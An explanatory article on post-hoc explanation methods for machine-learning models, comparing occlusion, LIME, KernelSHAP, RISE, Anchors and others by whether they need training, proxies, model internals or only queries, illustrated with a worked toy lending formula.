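# Which post-hoc explanation methods need training, require access to model internals, or are model-agnostic and black-box

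## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what access can it need?

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input into an output. Its developer chooses the function's general form, then trains it with an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model can take inputs that were not in the training data. Its output for such an input is called a prediction, even if it isn't about the future. Examples include a spam filter's label for an email, a lender's credit score and the next word in a chatbot's reply.

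A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained model, called the target model, gave a particular output. It is computed after training and leaves the model unchanged. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, uses "interpretability" only for this kind of readability and defines it as the degree to which a person can foresee or change the model's behavior by looking only at its structure. Large neural networks do badly by that measure, which is the usual reason for using post-hoc methods.

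People who want such explanations have different levels of access to the model. Seldon's *Introduction* to Alibi, its software library of explanation methods, mentions debugging image classifiers and auditing the models behind consumer loans. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points to people harmed by automated decisions, who may have a right to an explanation in the European Union. An engineer debugging a classifier can inspect the model's internals, while a borrower who was refused a loan has only the refusal letter.

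The borrower is asking about a single output, and an explanation of a single output is called "local." A "global" explanation describes a model's behavior over many inputs, for instance with a curve of predicted bicycle rentals against temperature, so it does not answer the borrower's question.

### Kinds of explanation

"Why this score?" admits several kinds of answer:

- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The parts, or features, may be the fields of a form, the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt.
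- Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to the output.
- A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have led to a different output.
- A rule is a set of conditions on the input that is enough to keep the output the same.

The target model f takes an input x with d features and returns a number f(x). Feature attribution gives each feature a score, φ₁ to φ_d, and training-data attribution gives each training example j a score ψⱼ. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use this notation in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* and add component attribution, which scores neurons or other internal parts of the model. They argue that all three forms of attribution share techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

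Scoring a model's input features directly requires much less access than scoring its training examples directly. The most direct way to score a feature is to change it and see what happens to the output, which anyone who can send inputs to the model can do. For a training example, the most direct method is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. This requires the training data, the training procedure and enough computing power to repeat the training for every example.

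An attribution describes the model, not the world. If a borrower's income gets a high attribution score, the model's output depends on the income field. This does not mean that a pay rise would make the borrower a better risk, or even that it would raise the credit score by the attributed amount, since a pay rise that comes with a new job may change other fields too. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attribution with causation a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

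### The lending example

A toy model makes the differences between methods easy to check by hand. A lender scores applicants with the formula

f = 0.30 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.20AB

The application form has three yes-or-no entries, A, B and C, each equal to 0 or 1. C does not appear in the formula, so it never affects the score. The applicant has A = B = C = 1 and scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.80.

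To say how much a feature contributed, a method needs something to compare the applicant with. That is the job of the reference input, which stands for the features being absent. Common choices, according to Sarpong and Commey, include a row of zeros, the population average, draws from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy of the picture. The reference applicant here has A = B = C = 0 and scores 0.30. Feature attribution then has to divide the difference between the two applicants,

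f(x) − f(x′) = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50,

among A, B and C, where x is the applicant and x′ the reference. A method whose scores always add up to this difference satisfies a property called completeness.

The last term of the formula makes the difference harder to divide among the entries. Starting from the reference applicant, changing A alone raises the score to 0.50, and changing B alone raises it to 0.40. Those steps of 0.20 and 0.10 account for 0.30 of the difference. The remaining 0.20 appears only when A and B are both 1, and the formula doesn't assign it to either one. The example includes C to show which methods, if any, give credit to an entry that the score never depends on.

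### Two senses of "black box"

The lender could print this formula on the back of the application form. If it does not, the applicant cannot see the formula, even though it has only four terms.

The phrase "black box" can refer to a model's complexity or to a lack of access to its internals, and either can occur without the other. Seldon notes that most writing on machine learning calls a model a black box if its workings are too complicated for a person to interpret. Alibi's documentation instead applies the phrase to explanation methods that need no access to the model's internals. A black-box method works from queries, each consisting of an input sent to the model and the output it returns. A white-box method needs information from inside the model, such as its weights, its structure or quantities that only someone running the model can compute.

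"Black box" can mean that a model is too complex to understand or that its internals are inaccessible. Only the second sense determines who can run which explanation method. The lending formula is simple, but an outsider who has never seen it can explain it only with black-box methods. A neural network with billions of published weights is too complex for anyone to read, but anyone with the hardware can run white-box methods on it.

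Seldon's *White-box and black-box models* explains the distinction in terms of code. Every model starts as an object that its owner can inspect. The owner can wrap that object in a function that takes in data and returns predictions, and a black-box method gets only the function. A method that needs only queries still may not work on every kind of model. Alibi's table of methods lists several counterfactual methods as black-box, but only for differentiable models, whose outputs vary smoothly with their inputs.

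### The levels of access

An explanation method can use only what the model's owner lets the method's user see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, divide model access into levels, each of which includes those before it: the output, then the scores behind the output, then the internal layers one by one. Adding gradients and training data gives the following levels for the lender's model.

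| Level | What it reveals about the applicant's case | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Label or text | "Approved" or "refused" | Black-box methods |
| Numerical scores or token probabilities | The number 0.80 | Gray-box methods |
| Gradients | How steeply the score changes with A, B and C | White-box methods |
| Activations and weights | The value of each term in the sum, and the coefficients 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20 | White-box methods |
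| Training data (separate from the ladder) | The past loans from which the lender derived the coefficients | Training-data attribution |

Ordinary customers get a label or a piece of text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to using Google Search or ChatGPT. Users of those services can submit repeated queries, but a loan applicant usually sees only the output for their own application and cannot resubmit the form with one entry changed to see what happens. Regulators often start with black-box access too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, describes the external regulator as a typical black-box investigator who depends on the model's holder for deeper access.

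Many models compute numbers before they arrive at an answer. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then selects a token, which is all that most users see. A gray-box method needs the logits or probabilities, but nothing else from inside the model. These numbers are useful because they can change even when the answer doesn't. If B changes from 1 to 0, the applicant's score falls from 0.80 to 0.50, but someone who sees only "approved" may not notice any difference.

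Whether a business customer gets these numbers depends on the supplier. Contracted evaluators, the outside specialists whom a developer hires to test a model, can negotiate for them. Developers have a reason to withhold them, because an evaluator could use log-probabilities (the logarithms of the pᵢ) to work out a model's size and details of its architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

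A method that needs a model's probabilities can be black-box for one product and grey-box for another, which complicates comparisons across fields. If the lender's software shows the loan officer 0.80, that number is the output and a query is enough to obtain it, but if the software shows only "approved", a query doesn't return the number. Seldon lets a black-box prediction function return class probabilities, while Casper and colleagues, who write about audits, classify sampling probabilities as grey-box access.

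A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature, giving the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes by a tiny amount, ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a neural network, software computes all the slopes together by working backward from the output to the input, which requires the running model. A decision tree has no useful slopes, because its output stays flat and then jumps. In practice, gradients are available only to whoever holds the weights, which for a proprietary model means the developer. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which would make gradients available to auditors by letting them run any computation on the model through an interface without being able to copy its parameters.

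Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay the same. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can compute the activations, gradients, logits and outputs. Access doesn't have to follow the order of the levels in the table, though, since an interface could return activations but no gradients. For a decision tree, the counterpart of the weights is the tree itself, with its branching conditions and the value at the end of each branch. Alibi's Tree SHAP, a feature-attribution method for tree models, depends on that structure.

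Developers have all of this for their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. Goyal and colleagues attribute firms' reluctance to share access more widely to the risk of exposing trade secrets and personal information. Charnock and colleagues report that contracted evaluators have often been limited to queries, but some now get much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Regulators may also have legal powers to obtain much more access than they start with. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request the weights of a general-purpose AI model when it evaluates one.

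Authors disagree on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of inner activations as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the term describes the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but none of the internals. In an audit report, "grey-box access" could therefore mean access to probabilities, some activations or logs, and readers have to check which.

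The training data is separate from the ladder because access to a model does not include access to its training data. In Cen and Alur's account, white-box access typically covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but not the training data. Casper and colleagues classify access to data as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to documentation and other background on how the developer built the system.

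Developers normally have the data, but a regulator can also have it without having access to the model's internals. According to the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, Article 74 gives the national authorities that enforce the Act full access to the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, as far as their tasks require it. They can get the source code only by making a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. For a high-risk system that a regulated bank uses in its financial services, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. If the lender's model fell under these rules, the supervisor could have the data on every past loan in the training set without ever seeing the model's formula.

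The loans would not reveal the formula either. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings. Training-data attribution therefore usually needs the data plus either gradients with respect to the model's weights or the means to retrain the model. Many feature-attribution methods need a set of ordinary inputs as a reference, but those inputs need not come from the training set.

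## How do the main methods compare on training, proxies, model type and access?

Four yes-or-no tests separate the methods:

- A method needs training if someone must fit parameters in advance, which the method then reuses for many inputs.
- A method uses a proxy if it queries or explains a separate model in place of the target. To check, trace the outputs behind the explanation. If the target produced all of them, there is no proxy.
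- A method is model-agnostic if it works on any class of model, from decision trees to neural networks. It may still be limited to one kind of data, such as images.
- A method is black-box if queries to the target are enough to run it, apart from any data it needs.

Most black-box methods work best with a number, such as a class probability. In the table below, "score" means any such number. If the lender's software shows only "approved" or "refused", an outsider can code these as 1 and 0, but the explanation won't reflect changes too small to alter the decision.

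Several methods in the table estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. Two rows describe recent methods for language models. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains a large language model by running standard methods on a smaller one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer using only the text that a language model returns.

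| Method | Needs training? | Uses a proxy? | Model-agnostic? | Black-box? | Data needed | Output the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (removes one feature at a time) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Reference input | Score |
| LIME (fits a small linear model around the input) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Typical feature values, for tabular data | Score |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values by sampling) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Background inputs | Score |
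| RISE (hides random parts of an image) | No | No | Yes | Yes | None | Score |
| Anchors (finds a rule that keeps the output the same) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Sample inputs, for tabular data | Label |
| Counterfactual search (finds a small change that alters the output) | Usually not | No | Often only differentiable models | Yes | Often none | Class probability |
| Integrated Gradients (adds up slopes between reference and input) | No | No | No: differentiable models | No: gradients | Reference input | Score |
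| DeepLIFT and LRP (pass the score back through the layers) | No | No | No: neural networks | No: weights and activations | Reference input, for DeepLIFT | Score |
| Grad-CAM (uses gradients to weight a network's internal image maps) | No | No | No: convolutional image networks | No: gradients and activations | None | Score |
| Attention rollout (combines attention patterns across layers) | No | No | No: transformers, the networks behind most language models | No: activations | None | None |
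| TreeSHAP (computes Shapley values from a tree's branches) | No | No | No: tree models | No: tree structure | None, or background inputs | None |
| L2X and INVASE (train a network to select features) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many inputs | Class probabilities, for L2X |
| FastSHAP (trains a network to output Shapley values) | Yes | By default | Yes | Yes | Many inputs | Class probabilities |
| Explanations borrowed from a smaller language model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sample inputs from the task | Label or text |
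| Energy-based text explainer (learns which prompt and response sentences belong together) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many prompts and responses | Text |
| Influence functions and TRAK (use gradients to score training examples) | Not necessarily | No | No: differentiable models | No: gradients for the weights | The training data | Score or loss |
| A model's own stated reasons | No | No | No: models that can answer questions about their output | Yes | None | Text |

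Of the 17 rows, 11 describe black-box methods. The other six describe methods that need access to the target model's internals, and each of those works only on a certain class of model. Only three rows describe methods that always require training, and four describe methods that use a proxy, at least by default.

### How the properties combine

Whether a method needs training is independent of how much access it needs. Integrated Gradients requires no training but needs the target model's gradients. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to output Shapley values in a single pass. The training uses only the target's class probabilities, and the method was tested on models including neural networks and tree models.

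LIME requires neither training nor access to model internals, but some set-ups of other methods use both. According to Seldon, the contrastive explanation method, a counterfactual method in Alibi, trains an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce typical inputs) to keep its counterfactuals realistic. If the target is a neural network built with the TensorFlow library, the method can also take gradients directly from it.

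"Black-box" and "model-agnostic" are harder to tell apart, because many authors use them as synonyms. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren et al., 2021) pairs "model-agnostic" with "black-box" and "model-specific" with "white-box". These properties usually go together, since a method that uses nothing from inside a model rarely depends on how the model works. But a method can be black-box without being model-agnostic, or the reverse. Asking a language model for its reasons is a black-box method because it requires only a chat window, but it doesn't work on a decision tree. Removing a training example and retraining works for any class of model, but it requires more than the ability to query the model.

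TreeSHAP is a white-box method that works only on tree-based models, because it calculates Shapley values from the tree's branches. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from queries alone, so it works on any model. Both can estimate the same values for the same applicant, but they need different access because they calculate those values differently. Seldon notes that white-box methods are typically faster.

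### Fitting a model without training an explainer

For each input, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) queries the target model on many altered copies of that input and fits a linear model to the outputs. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. LIME makes new copies and fits a new linear model for every input, reusing nothing from earlier ones, so it does not count as needing training under the test.

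Liu and colleagues estimate that explaining 50 inputs with LIME, at 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100 on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Explaining another 50 would cost the same again. A trained explainer has a large upfront cost, but each explanation then takes one pass through the explainer's own network.

KernelSHAP also solves a separate fitting problem for each input. It looks like a trained method because it needs data beforehand. In Alibi, the user has to call a function named "fit" before asking for an explanation, and Seldon's example passes it 100 rows of training data. KernelSHAP uses values from those rows to replace features that it treats as absent, but it doesn't learn anything from them. For the lender's model, the single reference applicant with A = B = C = 0 would be enough.

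The same "fit" command does different things for other methods in Alibi. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP needs no data, because the tree already records how many training examples went down each branch. For counterfactuals with reinforcement learning, the command starts a long training run, which produces a model that can generate counterfactuals on demand. The table lists counterfactual search as "usually not" needing training because this version does need it.

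TRAK, which scores training examples, is another borderline case. It can run on the target model alone, but its estimates improve if the user first trains several more copies of the model, none of which is an explainer, and averages over them.

### When a second model counts as a proxy

Many methods use a second model, but it is a proxy only if it stands in for the target. When Alibi's version of Anchors explains a text classifier, a language model generates realistic variations of the sentence, and the target classifies them. The language model is not a proxy, because every output used in the explanation comes from the target. Liu and colleagues use a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, to measure how close a new answer is to the original. The encoder is not a proxy either, because it only measures answers produced by another model.

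LIME fits a linear model to the target model's outputs near one input and then discards it. The linear model is not a proxy by this test, although the user reads its weights as the explanation.

L2X is harder to classify, but by the test above it uses a proxy. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) trains a selector and a predictor network together. The selector picks a fixed number of features, and the predictor is trained to reproduce the target's class probabilities from those features, with all the others set to zero. The target only receives complete inputs, so the evidence that the selected features are enough comes from the predictor. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as implicitly training a surrogate for the original model, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes the selector and predictor as jointly mimicking a fixed classifier.

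In the lending example, suppose A and C always had the same value in the training applications. The lender's formula ignores C, but the predictor could reproduce the score from B and C just as well as from A and B, so training would not stop the selector from choosing C. LIME or occlusion would query the target with C changed and A left alone, and the score would stay the same.

FastSHAP also uses a surrogate model by default, but the user can turn this off. Most models cannot make a prediction when some features are missing, so Jethani and colleagues train a surrogate that can, and use its outputs to train the explainer. They say the resulting scores reflect the information a feature carries rather than its algebraic role in the model. FastSHAP can also fill in missing features from reference inputs and query the target model directly. On a bank-marketing dataset, it estimated Shapley values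 accurately with the surrogate and with two alternatives that don't use one.

A proxy can change the access that a method needs. One 2010 method explains a classifier by its gradients. If the classifier is not available, the method builds an approximation from data and uses the gradients of that instead. In a table in *Learning to Explain*, Chen and colleagues therefore list it as model-agnostic and as requiring training, whereas they list ordinary gradient maps as neither. Proxies can also help with training-data attribution. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that current methods do not work on a model that reveals only its predictions, but that running them on a proxy can be an effective substitute. In both cases, the user can calculate exact gradients for the proxy but not for the original model.

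Both recent language-model methods use proxies, but only Rezaee and colleagues' method requires training. Liu and colleagues use an existing smaller model, so the user fits nothing to the target but still needs to query it some to check that the two models behave alike on the task. Rezaee and colleagues first train a model to recognize which prompts and responses belong together, then use it to train the explainer. Once trained, the explainer needs no further queries to the target.

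### Black-box methods with extra conditions

Counterfactual searches that assume a differentiable model use gradient descent to repeatedly adjust the input, moving the output toward the desired result. If the user cannot get gradients from the model, the software estimates them from queries by changing each feature by a tiny step and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. The default step in Seldon's `alibi.utils.gradients` module is 0.00000001.

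An applicant with A = 1 and B = C = 0 has a score of 0.50. If the lender's software accepts fractions, raising B to 0.01 raises the score to 0.503, so the estimated slope is 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3. The same change to C has no effect. The search therefore raises B, which is correct, since B = 1 would give a score of 0.80.

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a decision tree that gives the same scores for yes-or-no answers and treats anything below 0.5 as "no". Raising B to 0.01 leaves the score at 0.50. The estimated slope is zero for every feature, so the search has no direction to follow, even though the same counterfactual exists. Alibi's *Algorithm overview* marks such methods "BB*", meaning black-box on the assumption that the model is differentiable. They are also slow when run on queries alone, because each step takes at least one extra query per feature. Alibi's reinforcement-learning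 version doesn't need that assumption and uses only the model's predictions, but it has to be trained.

Another condition is that the user can query the model freely. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish between querying a model at will and having only a fixed set of its past decisions. They do not pursue the distinction, for lack of literature on it. It matters a great deal for the methods in the table, because Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and Anchors all need the model's output for altered inputs, which a log of past decisions probably won't contain.

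Some trained explainers could work from such a log. The training objectives of L2X and of FastSHAP with its default surrogate use the target's class probabilities only for complete, ordinary inputs, so a file of past applications with their probabilities would in principle be enough to train either one. Rezaee and colleagues train mainly on prompts and responses collected from the target. They add new queries with parts of the prompt removed, but found this step optional on standard benchmarks. The proxy makes all this possible by supplying the outputs that the log lacks. An investigator who has the log but cannot query the target cannot check those outputs against it.

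### Why published tables disagree

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys of explanation methods and related topics, and found taxonomies that varied in detail and depth. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that one method can belong to different branches of a taxonomy depending on the reader's perspective. Some disagreements come from columns with similar names but different meanings, and others look like mistakes.

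The word "training" causes the most confusion because the tables use it in two senses. In Chen and colleagues' table, the "Training" column shows whether a method has to learn from a dataset before it can explain anything, and the entry for KernelSHAP is "No". Alibi's column shows whether the user has to supply a dataset. It is labelled "Train" in Alibi's overview and "Train set req." in the *Alibi Explain* version of the table, where KernelSHAP has a tick. Both entries are correct, but a reader who takes Alibi's column as a list of trained explainers will wrongly include KernelSHAP.

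*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists LRP as model-agnostic in its table of methods for tabular data, but lists a variant, ε-LRP, as model-specific in its table for images. Both entries cite the same 2015 paper. The survey defines a model-agnostic method as one that can interpret any type of black-box model. The image table is right by that definition, because LRP passes a score back through a network's layers.

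The contrastive explanation method has the opposite entries, model-specific for tabular data and model-agnostic for images. The survey's text describes it as tailored to neural networks. Alibi's version can run on queries alone but still assumes a differentiable model, so "model-specific" is more accurate. Seldon's documentation is also inconsistent about "pertinent positives", the half of the method that finds features sufficient to keep a prediction the same. Its overview table lists them as black-box without qualification, but its list of drawbacks restricts them to differentiable models.

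At least two more entries in Bodria and colleagues' image table conflict with the tests above. The table marks RISE as model-specific, although RISE needs only the target model's scores for partly hidden images. This may be because RISE works only on images, but the table already has a separate column for data type. The table also marks influence functions as model-agnostic, although they need gradients with respect to the model's weights. Alibi classifies as white-box a related method that compares such gradients to find similar training examples.

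A single table row can also cover several methods. Bodria and colleagues list SHAP as model-agnostic in both of their tables, but in the text they name five ways of computing SHAP values and say that only the kernel version is model-agnostic. The others, including TreeSHAP for tree models, are for particular kinds of model. A reader of the tables alone might expect to run TreeSHAP on a neural network.

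Other taxonomies group methods by criteria other than access. Guidotti and colleagues use the problem a method solves, the form of its explanation, the type of model it can explain and the type of data. Sarpong and Commey use five mathematical choices, such as what a missing feature means and what the method compares the input with. They group KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP together because both depend on how the user defines a missing feature. This helps readers interpret the scores, but it doesn't show that KernelSHAP works through an ordinary prediction service while TreeSHAP needs the model file.

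## How do methods that only query the model work?

Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and Anchors change parts of the input, send the altered inputs to the target model and record its outputs. *Explaining by Removing* fits 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, into one framework. The framework describes each method by how it removes features, which model output it measures, and how it turns the results into a score for each feature.

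For the lender's model, removing a feature means changing its entry from the applicant's 1 to the reference applicant's 0. Since each of the three entries can be 1 or 0, there are eight possible applications.

| Entries left at 1 | Score | Decision, if the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Refused |
| A | 0.50 | Refused |
| B | 0.40 | Refused |
| C | 0.30 | Refused |
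| A and B | 0.80 | Approved |
| A and C | 0.50 | Refused |
| B and C | 0.40 | Refused |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | Approved |

Someone who doesn't know the formula can fill in this table by querying the model eight times. The methods differ in which rows they use and how they combine them.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides a feature and scores it by how far the model's output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used this method to check whether an image classifier was recognizing an object or relying on its surroundings. They covered different parts of a picture with a gray square and recorded the classifier's output each time. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the classifier's answer changed to "tennis ball".

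The lending example takes four queries, one for the full application and one for each entry reset to 0. Resetting A lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, so A gets 0.40. Resetting B lowers it to 0.50, so B gets 0.30. Resetting C changes nothing, so C gets 0.

These scores add up to 0.70, but the applicant is only 0.50 ahead of the reference applicant. Removing either A or B loses the whole 0.20 bonus for having both, so occlusion counts it twice.

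### LIME

LIME removes several features at once. Its original description, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words, or patches of similar pixels ("superpixels").
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off superpixel turns gray.
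3. Query the target model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The user sets the width σ.
5. Fit a linear model g that makes the weighted error Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² as small as possible, using only a limited number of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose first that all eight applications count equally. The best linear fit is then

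g = 0.25 + 0.30A + 0.20B,

which is wrong by 0.05 at every point. It gives the applicant 0.75 instead of 0.80, for example, because no sum of separate terms can reproduce a bonus that depends on two entries together.

If the weight halves with each entry that differs from the applicant's, the fit becomes roughly 0.21 + 0.33A + 0.23B. This fit is closer for the applicant, at 0.78, but much worse for the reference applicant, at 0.21 instead of 0.30. As the weights fall off faster, the coefficients approach occlusion's values of 0.40 and 0.30. The attribution therefore depends on σ, a setting that is not part of the lender's model.

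A linear fit can still expose a serious fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

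The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", switching off patches cannot reveal the reason, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, a linear model may fit badly. Users can detect a bad fit by comparing g with f on the altered copies. Explanations can also vary somewhat between runs, because each run draws new random copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations.

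### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values, which average over all orders, count the shared bonus only once. Each order starts from the reference applicant. In half of the six possible orders, A comes before B and raises the score by 0.20. In the other half, it comes after B and raises the score by 0.40, so its average contribution is 0.30. B contributes 0.10 or 0.30, for an average of 0.20, and C always contributes 0. These values sum to 0.50.

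The general formula groups together orders that have the same features in place before feature i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The number of features in S is |S|, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. With three features, the fractions are 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it holds one feature and 1/3 when it holds two. For A this gives

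φ_A = 1/3 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.30,

where S is in turn empty, B alone, C alone, and B with C.

The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only this formula has together. The values add up to the total payout, players with identical effects get equal amounts, a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing, and a player's value in two games added together is the sum of its values in each. Occlusion fails the first property on the lending example.

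KernelSHAP obtains the same values from a regression. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a linear fit like LIME's returns Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. The fit minimizes

Σ w(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]²,

where the inner sum covers the features in S and the weights are

w(S) = (d − 1) / [(d choose |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)].

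The weight is infinite when S is empty or contains every feature, so the linear model must match the target exactly at the reference input and at the input being explained. For the lender, this fixes the constant at 0.30 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.50. The other six applications each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit under these constraints is 0.30 + 0.30A + 0.20B. It is exact for both applicants but 0.10 too high when only one of A and B is 1.

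The coefficients match those of the equally weighted fit only because the lender's formula has no term involving all three entries. Adding a term 0.12ABC would raise each entry's Shapley value by 0.04, but would raise its coefficient in the equally weighted fit by only 0.03.

The two methods also weight the copies differently. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the input. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a copy that keeps nine of them the same weight as a copy that keeps only one, and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. The choice of weights also changes the explanations. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weights divide non-linear effects among features quite differently.

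According to Aas and colleagues, Shapley values and LIME differ in what they compare a prediction with. If a model predicts a driver's risk of a crash, Shapley values explain the gap between that driver's predicted risk and the average for all drivers, while LIME explains the gap between it and the average for similar drivers.

### RISE

RISE was designed for pictures, which have far too many pixels to remove one by one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the picture by thousands of random masks that darken some areas and leave others visible. Each masked picture goes to the target model, which returns a score for the class of interest. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

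importance of pixel λ = 1 / (N × E[M]) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the picture, N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(λ) is how visible mask i leaves pixel λ, E[M] is the average visibility, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

The masks start as coarse grids of 7 by 7 cells, with each cell randomly on or off. The software enlarges them smoothly to the size of the picture and shifts them by a random amount. Switching single pixels on and off instead would produce speckled pictures, and such small changes can make a classifier's output jump. It would also require many more samples, because there would be far more possible masks.

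On the lending form, with all eight combinations as masks, RISE gives A 0.65, the average of the four scores in which A stays at 1. B gets 0.60. C gets 0.50 even though the formula doesn't use it, because 0.50 is the average of all eight scores. RISE's values are meaningful only in comparison with each other, as on a heat map, so C's 0.50 is not a contribution.

### Anchors

Anchors returns a rule instead of scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) measures a rule by its precision and coverage. Precision is how often the model gives its original output on altered inputs that meet the rule, and it must be at least 0.95 in the paper's experiments. Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet the rule. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

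The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. To save queries, it chooses the ones that help most to distinguish the leading candidates. It needs only the model's decisions because it checks only whether the output stayed the same.

Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more, and the altered applications set each free entry to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rule "A = 1" has a precision of only 0.5, because half of the applications that satisfy it have B = 0 and the lender refuses them. The rule "A = 1 and B = 1" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, so it is the anchor.

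On data from Lending Club, a lending website, one anchor for predicting a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For scores in the middle range, the rule also needed the size of the loan. Cases near a decision boundary give longer rules. In one example based on census data, the model predicted a high salary with a probability of just 0.57, and the anchor had nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. A rule that long covers few other people and reveals little except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME may be preferable in such cases.

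### When the model returns only a decision

Most of these methods still run on a decision coded as 1 or 0, which Ribeiro and colleagues allow for in LIME, but the explanation can change. At a threshold of 0.60, the lender approves only the two applications in which A and B are both 1, so the visible output is 1 for those two and 0 for the other six.

| Method | A, B, C from the score | A, B, C from the decision |
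|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.40, 0.30, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| Linear fit, weight halving with each changed entry | 0.33, 0.23, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| RISE, applied to the form | 0.65, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 |

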